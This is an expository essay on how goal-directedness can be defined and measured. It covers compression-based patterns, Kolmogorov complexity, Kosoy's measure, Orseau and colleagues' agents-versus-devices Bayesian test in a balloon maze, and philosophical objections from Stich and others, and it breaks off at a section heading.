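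Finally, using the total assumes that every detail of the data is worth reproducing. Dennett points out that people often don't need that much detail. For some purposes frames A and C show the same pattern, bar code with 25% noise, although different dots are wrong. An observer watching a mouse look for cheese rarely cares at which corner it hesitated. But if she records only the error rate and not the individual errors, "50% noise" becomes a very short description of every frame. She still has to penalize errors somehow, or the least informative description will score best.

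In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, the philosopher of science James McAllister (2026) doubts that compression can show which patterns correspond to anything in the world. He points out that any data can be written as any pattern plus a record of the discrepancies. Suppose a real cause produces one pattern in the data, and no particular cause produces a second. An experimenter could then change the other causes at work so that the second pattern compresses the data better. Similarly, if a mouse on a fast conveyor belt heads for cheese, the record of its positions might compress best as the motion of the belt, although the mouse wants the cheese as much as ever.

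The objection shows that the smallest total can miss a goal when other influences dominate the data, so it helps to vary those influences before drawing a conclusion. McAllister goes further and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are, because something in the world must cause every component of the data. That conclusion wouldn't help an observer choose between goals, because the mouse's path also contains the pattern of a mouse that wants to avoid cheese, plus a great deal of noise.

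One of his examples from science is the height of the sea, in which oceanographers find several patterns. The Earth's rotation raises it by about 20 kilometres at the equator compared with the poles, and uneven gravity makes it some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add smaller differences. The more detailed patterns take longer to describe and leave less noise, but they don't make the simpler ones false. Likewise, a smaller total for a thermostat's switching rule would show only that the rule was the more economical account, which is all that matters under the definition of goal-directedness. It wouldn't show that the thermostat's goal was an illusion, contrary to Bennett's conclusion.

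### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

All these sums depend on the language of the description. Theorists fix the language by writing descriptions as computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of data x on a computer M, written K_M(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes M print x. The complexity of a policy is the length of the shortest program that takes any history of inputs and returns the system's action or the probability of each possible action. The complexity of a utility function is defined in the same way.

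No general method can calculate this number. Finding a short program gives an upper limit, but there may be a shorter one that nobody has found. Dennett's clause about whether anyone can find the description makes patterns independent of what people notice, but it likewise allows for patterns that nobody will ever find.

The choice of computer matters less than it might seem. The invariance theorem applies to any two universal computers, M and N, meaning computers that can run any program if they have a suitable interpreter for it. There is a constant c such that, for every x,

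K_M(x) ≤ K_N(x) + c.

The theorem holds because an interpreter that lets M run programs written for N, followed by the shortest program that prints x on N, will print x on M. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. If c is 1,000 bits, it hardly affects a description a million bits long. But it could reverse any ranking of descriptions of a 900-dot frame, so the theorem is little help with a small amount of data.

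For goal-directedness, the theorem also causes damage. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system, as an agent that optimises some function or as a device that turns inputs into outputs. They point out that if the devices include every possible program, they also include an interpreter for agents. This is a general planner, a program that takes a utility function and some beliefs, works out the best action and returns it. So for any policy that a goal explains,

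K(policy) ≤ K(utility function) + K(beliefs) + c,

where c is now the length of the planner.

Suppose that the goal of winning at chess takes 3,000 bits, including the rules, that the beliefs add nothing, and that the planner takes 2,000 bits. A mechanical description of a perfect player then needs at most 5,000 bits, however many games it has to cover. The goal explanation can be at most 2,000 bits shorter, and only because the observer didn't count the planner's length. A goal explanation can also reproduce any mechanical rule with a few extra characters, as with the twitching robot. The two kinds of explanation therefore never differ in length by more than a constant. If the difference is meant to measure how goal-directed a system is, a brilliant strategist in a complicated world can't score much higher than a perfect player of a fairly simple game.

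Even within this limit, the preference can be strong. With prior probabilities of 2^(−L), an advantage of 2,000 bits means odds of 2²⁰⁰⁰ to 1. More awkwardly, the "mechanical" description closest to the goal explanation consists of a goal and a planner. An observer could disqualify such programs, but then she would need a way to tell whether a program contains a goal, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

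### Charging for computation

Orseau and colleagues discuss one remedy, the speed prior proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The usual prior over programs, named after Ray Solomonoff, depends only on their length. The speed prior also favours programs that run quickly. Roughly, doubling a program's running time halves its probability, as does adding one bit to its length.

The speed prior penalizes a device that contains a planner for the computation its planning requires. Searching all 30⁸⁰ (about 2³⁹³) possible chess games of forty moves a side adds about 393 bits to the penalty. A planner that looks only six moves ahead examines about 729 million sequences, which adds about 29 bits for the turn. The speed prior thus weakens the effect of the invariance theorem much more for exhaustive planning than for the short searches that a practical program might make.

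But it introduces the opposite bias. In Orseau and colleagues' comparison, the prior for an agent penalizes only the complexity of its utility function. The observer works out the best actions with the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows if the agent keeps choosing well. This calculation adds no penalty. Orseau and colleagues warn that if any device can also be described as an agent, everything may look like an agent.

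Suppose a device follows a 100-bit rule that takes about a million steps to compute. A million is about 2²⁰, so the running time adds 20 bits, for a total of 120. Describing the same device as an agent that wants to follow the rule might take only 105 bits. The total is 15 bits lower only because the slow calculation now counts as planning.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents to compensate, for example by giving a utility function of length ℓ(u) a prior of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). The rule-following agent would then take 210 bits and lose to the device. But they don't derive the factor of two, and it penalises long goals heavily. The 3,000-bit chess goal would count as 6,000 bits, while a device containing the same goal, the 2,000-bit planner and an exhaustive search would take about 5,393, so the correction would favour describing the perfect player as a device.

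The observer could instead count planning time against both explanations. A device that contains the planner then has the same running time as the agent, and the only remaining difference is the length of the planner. So the result depends heavily on whether the observer's planning time is counted. For people, leaving it out is perhaps fair, since they are used to asking what they would do in someone else's place. Orseau and colleagues mention a prior that accounts for the observer's computing power and background knowledge, but they don't develop it.

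### Short explanations that nobody can use

An alignment researcher trying to define "better explained" proposed judging explanations by accuracy, power and simplicity. A reader pointed out that the Standard Model of particle physics does very well on all three, since it is short for what it covers and accurately describes almost everything that happens on Earth. By these criteria, it would be an excellent explanation of any behaviour, yet nobody can use it to predict where a mouse will go.

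The researcher agreed that the difficulty of computing a prediction also has to count. He thought he could ignore it for now, because he would compare goals only with algorithms. Goals might be harder to compute with, but he thought the difference would be fairly uniform. This seems doubtful. "It wants to win" is a goal in both noughts and crosses and chess. In noughts and crosses there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the squares, so a computer can find the best move almost at once. The rules of chess are somewhat longer, but the search is beyond any computer.

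The Standard Model is also less simple than it looks, because predicting the mouse's behaviour requires the state of every particle in it as well as the laws. Dennett's example of the Game of Life shows the difference between the length of a description and the work of predicting from it, in a world with trivial laws. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off. Anyone who knows the starting position can predict every later step without error.

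One could in principle build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. The science writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it would need about 10¹³ cells. Dennett estimated that predicting a chess move from the rule governing the cells would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. At a billion cells a second, that would take around thirty years. An observer who knows that the cells are playing chess can work out White's most likely move in her head. This takes far less computation, but she may be wrong, because the chess program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

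To make this prediction, she needs a key that says which arrangement of cells stands for which move. The key is part of her explanation, and an elaborate enough key could make almost anything look like a game of chess. Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The key is short for a computer that displays its moves on a screen, but for a system with unfamiliar outputs it might be longer than the description of the goal.

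Some philosophers have tried to include computing time in the definition of a pattern. McAllister reports that James Ladyman and Don Ross replace the length of a description with its logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program takes to produce the data. They also require that no shallower real pattern supports the same predictions. McAllister objects that this requirement would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that its only justification is convenience. Dennett accepted that the balance between simplicity and error varies with the purpose. Engineers, for example, use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for most calculations because it is easier and the errors are tolerable.

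### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, uses Kolmogorov complexity in a different way. She compares the length of a goal with the length of the programs that could achieve as much. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is greater than 0, if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

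if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

The prior ζ represents the system's beliefs about its environment, and U represents its goal. E_ζπ[U] is π's expected utility under those beliefs. The condition before the comma selects every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, and K(π′) is the length of the shortest program for π′.

The right-hand side includes a penalty for the goal, K(U), and one for the beliefs, D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ). K(U) is the complexity of the utility function. D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) measures in bits how far the ascribed beliefs ζ depart from ζ₀, Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to environments with short programs. If ζ₀ gave each of two environments a probability of 1/2 and ζ gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty for the beliefs would be about 0.74 bits. It would be infinite if ζ gave zero probability to an environment with nonzero probability under ζ₀. The number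 g is the length of the shortest program that does as well, minus both penalties.

Suppose again that the goal of winning at chess takes 3,000 bits to describe and the ascribed beliefs take another 50. If every program that plays at least as well as the system needs 4,500 bits or more, the system's goal-directed intelligence is at least 1,450. If someone finds an equally good program of 3,040 bits, this goal no longer gives the system any goal-directed intelligence. When no computable policy can do as well as π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls the policy perfectly goal-directed. Such a policy must be optimal, because computable policies can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely.

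The definition handles the trivial goals that cause problems elsewhere. A policy always does as well as itself, so g cannot exceed the length of the policy's own program. A robot that twitches once a second has a very short program and therefore a very low g, whatever goal and beliefs an observer ascribes to it. If the robot twitches at the toss of a coin, the utility function that rewards its exact behaviour is as long as the behaviour, so nothing is left after subtracting the function's length. With a constant utility function, every policy does equally well, including one whose program is only a few bits long, so g is again very low.

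The general planner also puts an upper limit on g. If the beliefs add nothing to the description length and a 2,000-bit planner can match the system for any utility function it receives, g can't be much more than 2,000. For such a system, Kosoy's measure reflects the length of program needed to pursue the goal well, beyond the length needed to state the goal.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) restates the definition as a search for the utility function and the computer that make the difference in complexity as large as possible. If the observer could choose any computer, she could pick one on which a utility function of her choice takes one bit to describe and every useful policy takes a million, so any system could score as highly as she liked. She therefore has to fix the computer before she looks for a goal, and even then the invariance theorem leaves g uncertain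 by a constant.

For a given goal and beliefs, Kosoy's g depends on the policy only through its expected utility, so it doesn't measure how well the goal explains behaviour. Two chess programs that win equally often get the same g for winning, even if one plays in an eccentric style that nobody could predict. A two-part description would be longer for the eccentric program because it would have to specify the eccentricities. The 2021 reviewers similarly noticed that a high g sets a minimum length for the policy's description but no maximum, although one would expect a policy that a goal explains well to have a fairly short description.

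A thermostat gets the maximum score for wanting a steady temperature on MEG, the measure from MacDermott and colleagues, but almost nothing on Kosoy's measure, because the rule for its switch is about as short as a description of the goal. The two measures also treat failure differently. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum MEG score, but it scores zero for wanting cheese on Kosoy's measure, because every policy gets at least as much cheese.

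Kosoy also showed that, of two policies with the same goal and beliefs, the one with the higher g must have the higher expected utility. If the other policy did at least as well, any program that matched its performance would also match the first policy's. The shortest such program would then be at least as long, and the other policy's g at least as high. This fits the reviewers' requirement that goal-directedness should increase with efficiency, but it also makes g partly a measure of skill. A weak chess player may plainly want to win and still score nothing for that goal if a short enough program plays as well.

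## A full comparison of goal explanations with mechanical ones

Unlike MEG and Kosoy's measure, Orseau and colleagues' method tests whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than a mechanism does. It builds on their distinction between agents, which optimise some function, and devices, which turn inputs into outputs. The method specifies which goals and mechanisms to consider, the prior weight of each, and how often a system may depart from its goal or rule. An observer can then use a record of the system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent.

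### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples before giving any formulas. One is a stone falling along a parabola. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path, which is easier to predict with Newton's laws. Another is a thermostat, which they regard as a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

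The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The full program also searches through future moves, but the network only reacts to the current position and still plays at a high level. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that an entirely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance.

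They did not calculate anything for these examples, and the AlphaGo comparison assumes that the mechanical description must list the network's weights. But the program that trained the network also determines the weights. If that program needs little outside data, it could be much shorter than the list, though it would take far longer to run.

Orseau and colleagues meant devices to be a formal version of Dennett's physical stance, and they left the design stance aside. A critic replied that devices look more like the design stance, since a system that runs in circles can be described without simulating any physics. Devices fit neither stance well, because a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" contains neither physics nor any account of what the parts are for. This makes such a rule a reasonable candidate for the purpose-free mechanical explanation that the definition of goal-directedness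 needs.

### Averaging over devices and agents

The observer begins with a set of devices, each of which gives a probability for the system's next action after any history of inputs and actions. Each device d also has a prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that the devices jointly give to the observed actions is a weighted average, which statisticians call a mixture:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, d).

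The agents come from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for each step, and the learner looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, much as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model infers a figure's goal from its path. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, this normally identifies which goal a system is optimising. Orseau and colleagues adapted it to test whether the system is better described as having a goal at all.

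For each reward function u, the observer works out the best action at every step. The general framework allows the agent to be unsure about its environment and to learn by Bayes' rule, but in the experiments the agent knows the layout from the start. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes with an ε-greedy error model, in which the agent makes a mistake with probability ε and a mistaken action is never one of the best. The observer doesn't know ε, so they average over every value from 0 to 1, treating all values as equally likely.

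Suppose there are four possible actions and exactly one is best at each step. If the system takes the best action k times in T steps, the average is

π_u = (1/3)^(T−k) / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k steps out of T. A system that is right ten times out of ten gets 1/11, or about 0.09. One that is right eight times gets about 0.0002, which is still some 235 times the probability of guessing all ten actions blindly.

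When several actions are equally good, the method divides the probability among them. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is a poor explanation. Over ten steps, it gives the observed path a probability of only (1/4)¹⁰ × 1/11, or about 9 in 100 million.

The observer averages over the goals as well, using a prior weight w_u for each, which gives the mixture of agents, M_g = Σ w_u × π_u. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior probability of 1/2 each, so Bayes' rule reduces to

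P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

### Four balloons in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon, and each gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else.

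The devices are much more short-sighted. They respond only to their last move and to what is in the next cell in that direction, which may be a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A device without errors has one fixed action for each context, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, more than 10¹⁴. One of them keeps going straight until it meets a wall and then turns.

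Devices can make errors too. Within each context, the method initially treats every way of dividing the probability among the four actions as equally likely. As a result, if the system has been in a context n times and chosen an action m of those times, the probability that it chooses that action next is (m + 1)/(n + 4). An action that it repeats every time therefore has a probability of 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

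The table gives the results for six paths. The middle columns show the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gives to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction. Orseau and colleagues round most of the final probabilities to 0.00 or 1.00, but readers can calculate them more exactly from the logarithms.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
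| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | about 3 in 100 million |
| Changing goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost exactly 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

Apart from the random path, the results are so one-sided that the equal priors hardly matter. The least one-sided is for the path to the magenta balloon, where the evidence favours an agent by about 940 to 1. Even an observer who initially thought a device a hundred times as likely as an agent would then give an agent a probability of about 0.9.

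The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route takes 36. It still counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach, and a rule based on the next cell does not easily explain a route that gets there at all. Random guessing would have scored 66 × ln 4, or about 91.5, and both mixtures predicted the path better than that.

For the random path, chance would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The method compares only its two classes and assumes that one of them is responsible, so the 0.92 probability of a device doesn't mean that any device explains the path. If the observer added pure chance as a third possibility and gave all three equal priors, chance would get a probability of about 95%.

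A simple reactive rule predicts the wall-following triangle's path better than wanting a balloon does. The result doesn't show whether the rule also predicts the path better than wanting to avoid walls does, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. People may be tempted to say the triangle has that goal, though Orseau and colleagues think the triangle seems to lose this appearance of agency once somebody describes it with a simple reactive rule.

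The path with a change of goal shows most clearly how much the result depends on the available explanations. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had noted that people often change goals midway, so for this path Orseau and colleagues used agents that can do so. At step t, such an agent switches to a different goal with probability 1/(t + 1). Switches therefore become rarer over time, and allowing them reduces the score only slightly if the agent never switches. The observer can also track the probability of each goal along the way. By the tenth step, these probabilities showed clearly that the triangle wasn't heading for the magenta balloon, but not yet which of the others it was heading for.

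Without switching, the agents' score for the same path is 92.14, much worse than the devices' 64.49. Orseau and colleagues don't give a final probability for this version, but with equal priors these scores imply about a one-in-a-trillion chance that the triangle is an agent. Allowing switching raises that probability to nearly 1.

The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves, so they could not check the method's answers against an independent fact about whether the triangle was an agent. The tests show that the method agrees with intuition in simple cases. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the method with human judgements, but they had not done so.

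### Ten steps along a corridor

A smaller example makes it possible to follow the whole calculation. The triangle moves right for ten steps along an empty corridor, and each step is the single best action for reaching the red balloon. If the other three goals call for different moves, they add almost nothing, so the agents give the path a probability of about

M_g = 1/4 × 1/11 = 0.0227.

The triangle stays in the same context throughout, with an empty cell ahead and "right" as its last move. For the devices, the learning rule gives

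M_d = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 6 × 10!/13! = 0.0035.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.0227/(0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

The agents do better because they have less to learn. Once the goal is fixed, only the error rate is unknown, and averaging over it gives the best action a probability of 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4. The devices start from 1/4 and have to learn each context separately. If ten steps towards the balloon had taken the triangle through five contexts, each visited twice, the path would have had a probability of (1/4 × 2/5)⁵, or 0.00001, under the devices, and the probability of an agent would have been above 0.999. This is close to Bennett's unity condition, since the goal does better because it covers cases that would otherwise need separate rules.

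But "keep going straight" is an obvious explanation for ten steps in a straight line. The devices already include this rule, but it gets no special weight among the enormous number of alternatives. Suppose an observer gives it a quarter of the device prior and leaves the other three-quarters as before. The rule predicts all ten steps with certainty, so M_d becomes

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.0035 = 0.2526,

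and the probability of an agent falls from 0.87 to about 0.08. The triangle's behaviour is exactly the same, and only the list of rivals has changed.

Part of this fall occurs because the new rule never makes errors, while the agents might. If the observer averages over the rule's error rate as she does for the agents, the rule gives the path a probability of 1/11, and the probability of an agent is about 0.47. She is still undecided about a path that looked fairly purposeful when she compared agents with the original devices.

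The set of goals matters in the same way. Suppose the maze had a hundred balloons instead of four, each equally likely to be the goal, and none of the new ones lay in the triangle's direction. With the original devices, the probability of an agent would be only about 0.21, because the prior for the red balloon would drop from 1/4 to 1/100. The observer's answer depends on which goals and mechanisms she considers and how she divides the prior probability among them.

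### Whether longer observation helps

If the corridor continues, the two observers' probabilities move further apart the longer they watch. With the original devices, the odds in favour of an agent after n steps in a straight line are (n + 2)(n + 3)/24. At 100 steps they are about 438 to 1, which is a probability of 0.998. For the observer who took "keep going straight" seriously and allowed it no errors, the probability of an agent has fallen to 0.01 by then. If she does allow it errors, the probability is almost exactly 0.5 and will stay there.

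Orseau and colleagues note that if the devices include every computable one, the prior soon stops influencing predictions. Indeed, by the hundredth step both observers expect the triangle to keep going. But this doesn't settle whether the goal explanation or the mechanical one is right, because data can't change the relative odds of two explanations that predict the same actions equally well.

The observers need to see the triangle do something that their explanations predict differently. Suppose the corridor ends after the tenth step and the triangle turns towards the red balloon. The agents' probability for the whole path is then 1/4 × 1/12, or 0.0208. "Keep going straight" has failed, and this context is new to the remaining devices, so they give the turn a probability of 1/4. For the observer who had added the rule without errors, the turn raises the probability of an agent from 0.08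 to 0.97.

She could respond by replacing her rule with "keep going straight and turn left at walls". If she gave this rule a quarter of the device prior too, the probability would fall back to about 0.08. To prevent this after every surprise, she has to fix the devices and their weights before she looks. She also needs a reason to give complicated rules less weight, such as a prior based on description length. The more irregular turns a route has, the longer the rule must then be, while the description of the goal of reaching the red balloon stays the same length. This advantage is limited because the invariance theorem guarantees a device that contains a planner and the goal.

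Experiments help to identify an agent's goal more than passive observation does. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can in principle identify the goal if the observer can test the agent in environments of their own design. But the observer must also be able to observe everything, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments. The result therefore helps to decide which goal a system has after someone has assumed that the system is an agent.

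### Accidental agents and other baselines

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to the method. They take it to define an agent by how far an objective compresses its behaviour, and one objection is that a simple setting with only a few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. The formulas support this in the simplest case. If a system has two actions and one context, and each goal favours one of the actions, averaging over the agents' error rates is the same calculation as averaging over the devices. The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at exactly 1/2, whatever it does and however long it is observed.

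Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system does, so it may count something that serves a goal by accident as an agent. Their example is a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. An observer might list staying put as one of four actions the rock could take, and blocking the water as one of four goals it could have. Ten moments of lying still would give the same figures as the ten steps along the corridor, and the method would assign a probability of 0.87 to the rock being an agent. Giving "never moves" a fair share of the device prior would correct this, but the observer has to think of including it. Kenton and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system would have acted differently if its actions had different effects, and the rock would still have stayed put.

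Later researchers have mostly compared goal explanations with something other than a mechanical one. MacDermott and colleagues call the method the closest to their own, but they compare goals with pure chance. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera also use random policies as the baseline. They compare two ways of producing a policy, either picking an action at random for each state or picking a reward function at random and taking a policy that is best for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, all equally likely under the first procedure. If one of them were the best policy for one reward function in a thousand, its score would be about 1,000.

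Nobody can check every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p). They trained classifiers on 10,000 small random environments, half with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most informative feature was whether the policy kept the system in the same state, which optimal policies tended not to do.

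They recognised that random policies are a very poor baseline for a highly coherent system, because the two may be too easy to tell apart. One of their alternatives compares policies that are best for sparse rewards, which only a few states or transitions provide, with policies that are best for rewards spread over all states or transitions. The rival explanation is then another, more complicated goal. A policy could score well against random behaviour but badly on this test.

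Xu and Rivera tried a rough equivalent on Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They trained some copies on maths problems using feedback about one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, and others using feedback about every token. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds of training, even on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained with feedback about ten tokens in between. The experiment didn't test the further assumption that feedback on a single token makes a model more goal-directed.

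The choice of baseline can also change which goal an observer infers. In some versions of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer interprets behaviour as a departure from a reference policy, which is what the system would do without the reward. Suppose a robot turns left four times out of five. If the reference policy turns left half the time, the robot seems to be getting some reward for turning left, but if the reference policy also turns left four times out of five, no reward is needed to explain its behaviour. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) compares two reference policies on simulated control tasks, using the same demonstrations and training settings. Which policy worked better depended on the task. The paper also notes that demonstrations alone can't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without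 additional assumptions.

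## Systems that pursue a goal badly

People can easily see that a weak chess player wants to win. That goal predicts his moves less accurately than a strong player's, because he often makes moves that don't serve it. Adding an error rate can account for random mistakes, but many failures follow a pattern. When they do, the observer has to decide whether the system has the expected goal and pursues it badly, or has a different goal and pursues it well.

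### Two kinds of competence

The 2021 review distinguishes ideal accomplishment, which is success across many circumstances, from efficiency in moving towards the goal. The intentional stance requires only a little ideal accomplishment, because success also depends on true beliefs, enough ability and some luck. Suppose a woman drives straight to a bakery that closed last month. She gets no bread, but someone who knew what she wanted and believed could have predicted her route. If she had driven around at random, her route would have given no evidence that she wanted bread.

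Efficiency matters much more, because the last step of Dennett's procedure assumes that the system takes the best action it can, judged by its own beliefs. The woman made no real progress towards getting bread, but she was perfectly efficient given her beliefs. A driver who makes pointless detours but comes home with bread fits the assumption less well.

Even so, a system can be less efficient than another and just as goal-directed. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of its actions instead of always taking the best one. It is meant to be able to run a successful paper clip factory without turning everything it can reach into paper clips. Suppose it has 1,000 actions and picks from the top 100 with equal probability. Knowing its goal then improves on a blind guess by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per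 decision, compared with about 10 bits for a system that always takes the best action. The quantilizer seems to have the goal just as much, so the lower figure reflects how much its behaviour reveals about the goal.

### The wasp and the losing chess player

Rogers had proposed judging explanations by accuracy, power and simplicity. Rogers's essay *Goal-directedness* describes two cases in which those criteria favour the wrong goal. In one, a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. The goal of collecting sugar explains most of the wasp's flight, but the goal of ending up in the trap also explains how the flight ends. Rogers found that ending up in the trap ranks higher as a goal for most reasonable choices of measure, although we have good reason to think that wasps don't want to be trapped.

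The other case is a chess program called Shallow Green, which often loses to the much stronger Deep Blue. Suppose it loses nine games out of ten. For an observer who looks only at the results and expects a program to get the result it wants with probability 0.9, the odds in favour of "it wants to lose" are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

More varied evidence helps in both cases. A program that wanted to lose would also lose to beginners, which it could easily do by giving away pieces. A wasp that wanted the trap would fly into one with no sugar in it. But this evidence doesn't fully support the original explanations. Even if an observer knew the wasp's whole policy, "it wants to bring sugar home" would still give the wrong prediction whenever a baited trap was nearby. These errors are systematic, so assuming a higher error rate for the wasp only makes the explanation vaguer about everything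 else it does.

### Stich's objection

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that irrationality was a devastating problem for Dennett's theory. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), which dates from the early 1980s, he describes an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. We often give explanations like these, and each describes someone who failed to draw a conclusion from what he believed. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so neither explanation could be true of it.

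Desires raise a similar problem. One of Stich's characters knows that a single taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants the bar at the checkout, and he buys and eats it. If a system has only the desires it ought to have, nobody can say that he wants the chocolate.

Stich finds two answers in Dennett's writings and calls them the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, the predictor keeps the assumption of ideal rationality and blames a failed prediction on some unexpected belief or desire. In a 1980 reply to an earlier criticism by Stich, Dennett argued that evidence for one of two contradictory beliefs is the best sort of evidence against the other.

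Stich answers that people don't reason like this. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich doesn't suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him, but that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. People look for hidden motives only when they can't imagine making the mistake themselves. Stich imagines a safety engineer whose data logically implied that an explosion was coming, but nobody proved the theorem needed to show this until six months after the accident. Nobody would blame the engineer for missing it. But if another employee had memorised the instruction to evacuate when a red light flashed, saw it flash and did nothing, people wouldn't accept the excuse that "it just never occurred to me".

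The hard line also relies on natural selection to make beliefs mostly true and reasoning mostly sound. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. For example, when other food is plentiful, an animal that once fell ill after eating something may do well to treat everything similar as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

On the soft line, the predictor describes people as imperfect intentional systems and learns by observation which weaknesses in memory or reasoning to attribute to them. Dennett doubted this approach, and compared setting a permissible level of error to adding a rule to chess that a game with up to *k* illegal moves is still legal. By 1981 he was more sympathetic. He granted that people learn about each other's failings from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a framework still based on what it would be rational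 to believe and do.

Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one but would drop the ideal of rationality. In his view, we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, which is why familiar mistakes are easier to make sense of than bizarre ones. This seems right about people. For a wasp or a machine, whose mistakes may look nothing like ours, an ideal with stated departures from it is more useful than a comparison with ourselves.

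### Adding limits to the explanation

Rogers's repair is in effect a formal version of the soft line. The observer adds limits to the goal and predicts what an agent would do if it pursued the goal as well as those limits allowed.

A system may pursue a goal badly because its reasoning is limited. A chess program can compute the immediate result of each move but not every way the game might go. An observer can state how many positions the program examines per move and how it evaluates them, for example by comparing the number of pieces on each side. A system may also lack knowledge. Players of liar's dice can't see each other's dice, and other agents may have poor sensors, too little memory or unreliable informants.

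The remaining limits concern beliefs about how the world works. Shallow Green has a stored list of endgames it can win, but it treats its two knights as different pieces. If it reaches a listed endgame with the other knight on the board, it may fail to recognise the position and lose.

To describe such beliefs, Rogers uses two models of the world. The base model is the observer's own, and the explainer model is the one the explanation ascribes to the agent. A transformation turns the base model into the explainer model by splitting one state into two, merging two into one, removing actions or changing their results. For Shallow Green, it splits each position that has one knight into two states.

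If an animal can't tell poisonous berries from sweet ones, the transformation merges the two kinds. Rogers gives the poisonous berries a value of −100 and the sweet ones +2. If one plant in ten is poisonous, a berry of unknown kind is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 2 = −8.2, so the animal sensibly avoids both kinds. With these values, avoiding them is the better choice whenever more than about one plant in fifty is poisonous. An observer who can tell the berries apart will think the animal is passing up good food.

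In the explainer model, the wasp's goal is still to bring food home, but it overestimates its chance of escaping the trap. Suppose the sugar in the trap is worth 10 if the wasp gets it home, and nectar from a nearby flower is worth 2. If the real chance of escape is 1%, the trap has an expected value of only 0.1. A wasp that "believes" the chance is 90% values the trap at 9 and flies in.

One way to test this explanation is to see whether the wasp keeps trying to get out. It should if it is mistaken about the exit, but it would have no reason to leave if it wanted to be in the trap.

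### What the limits add to the length

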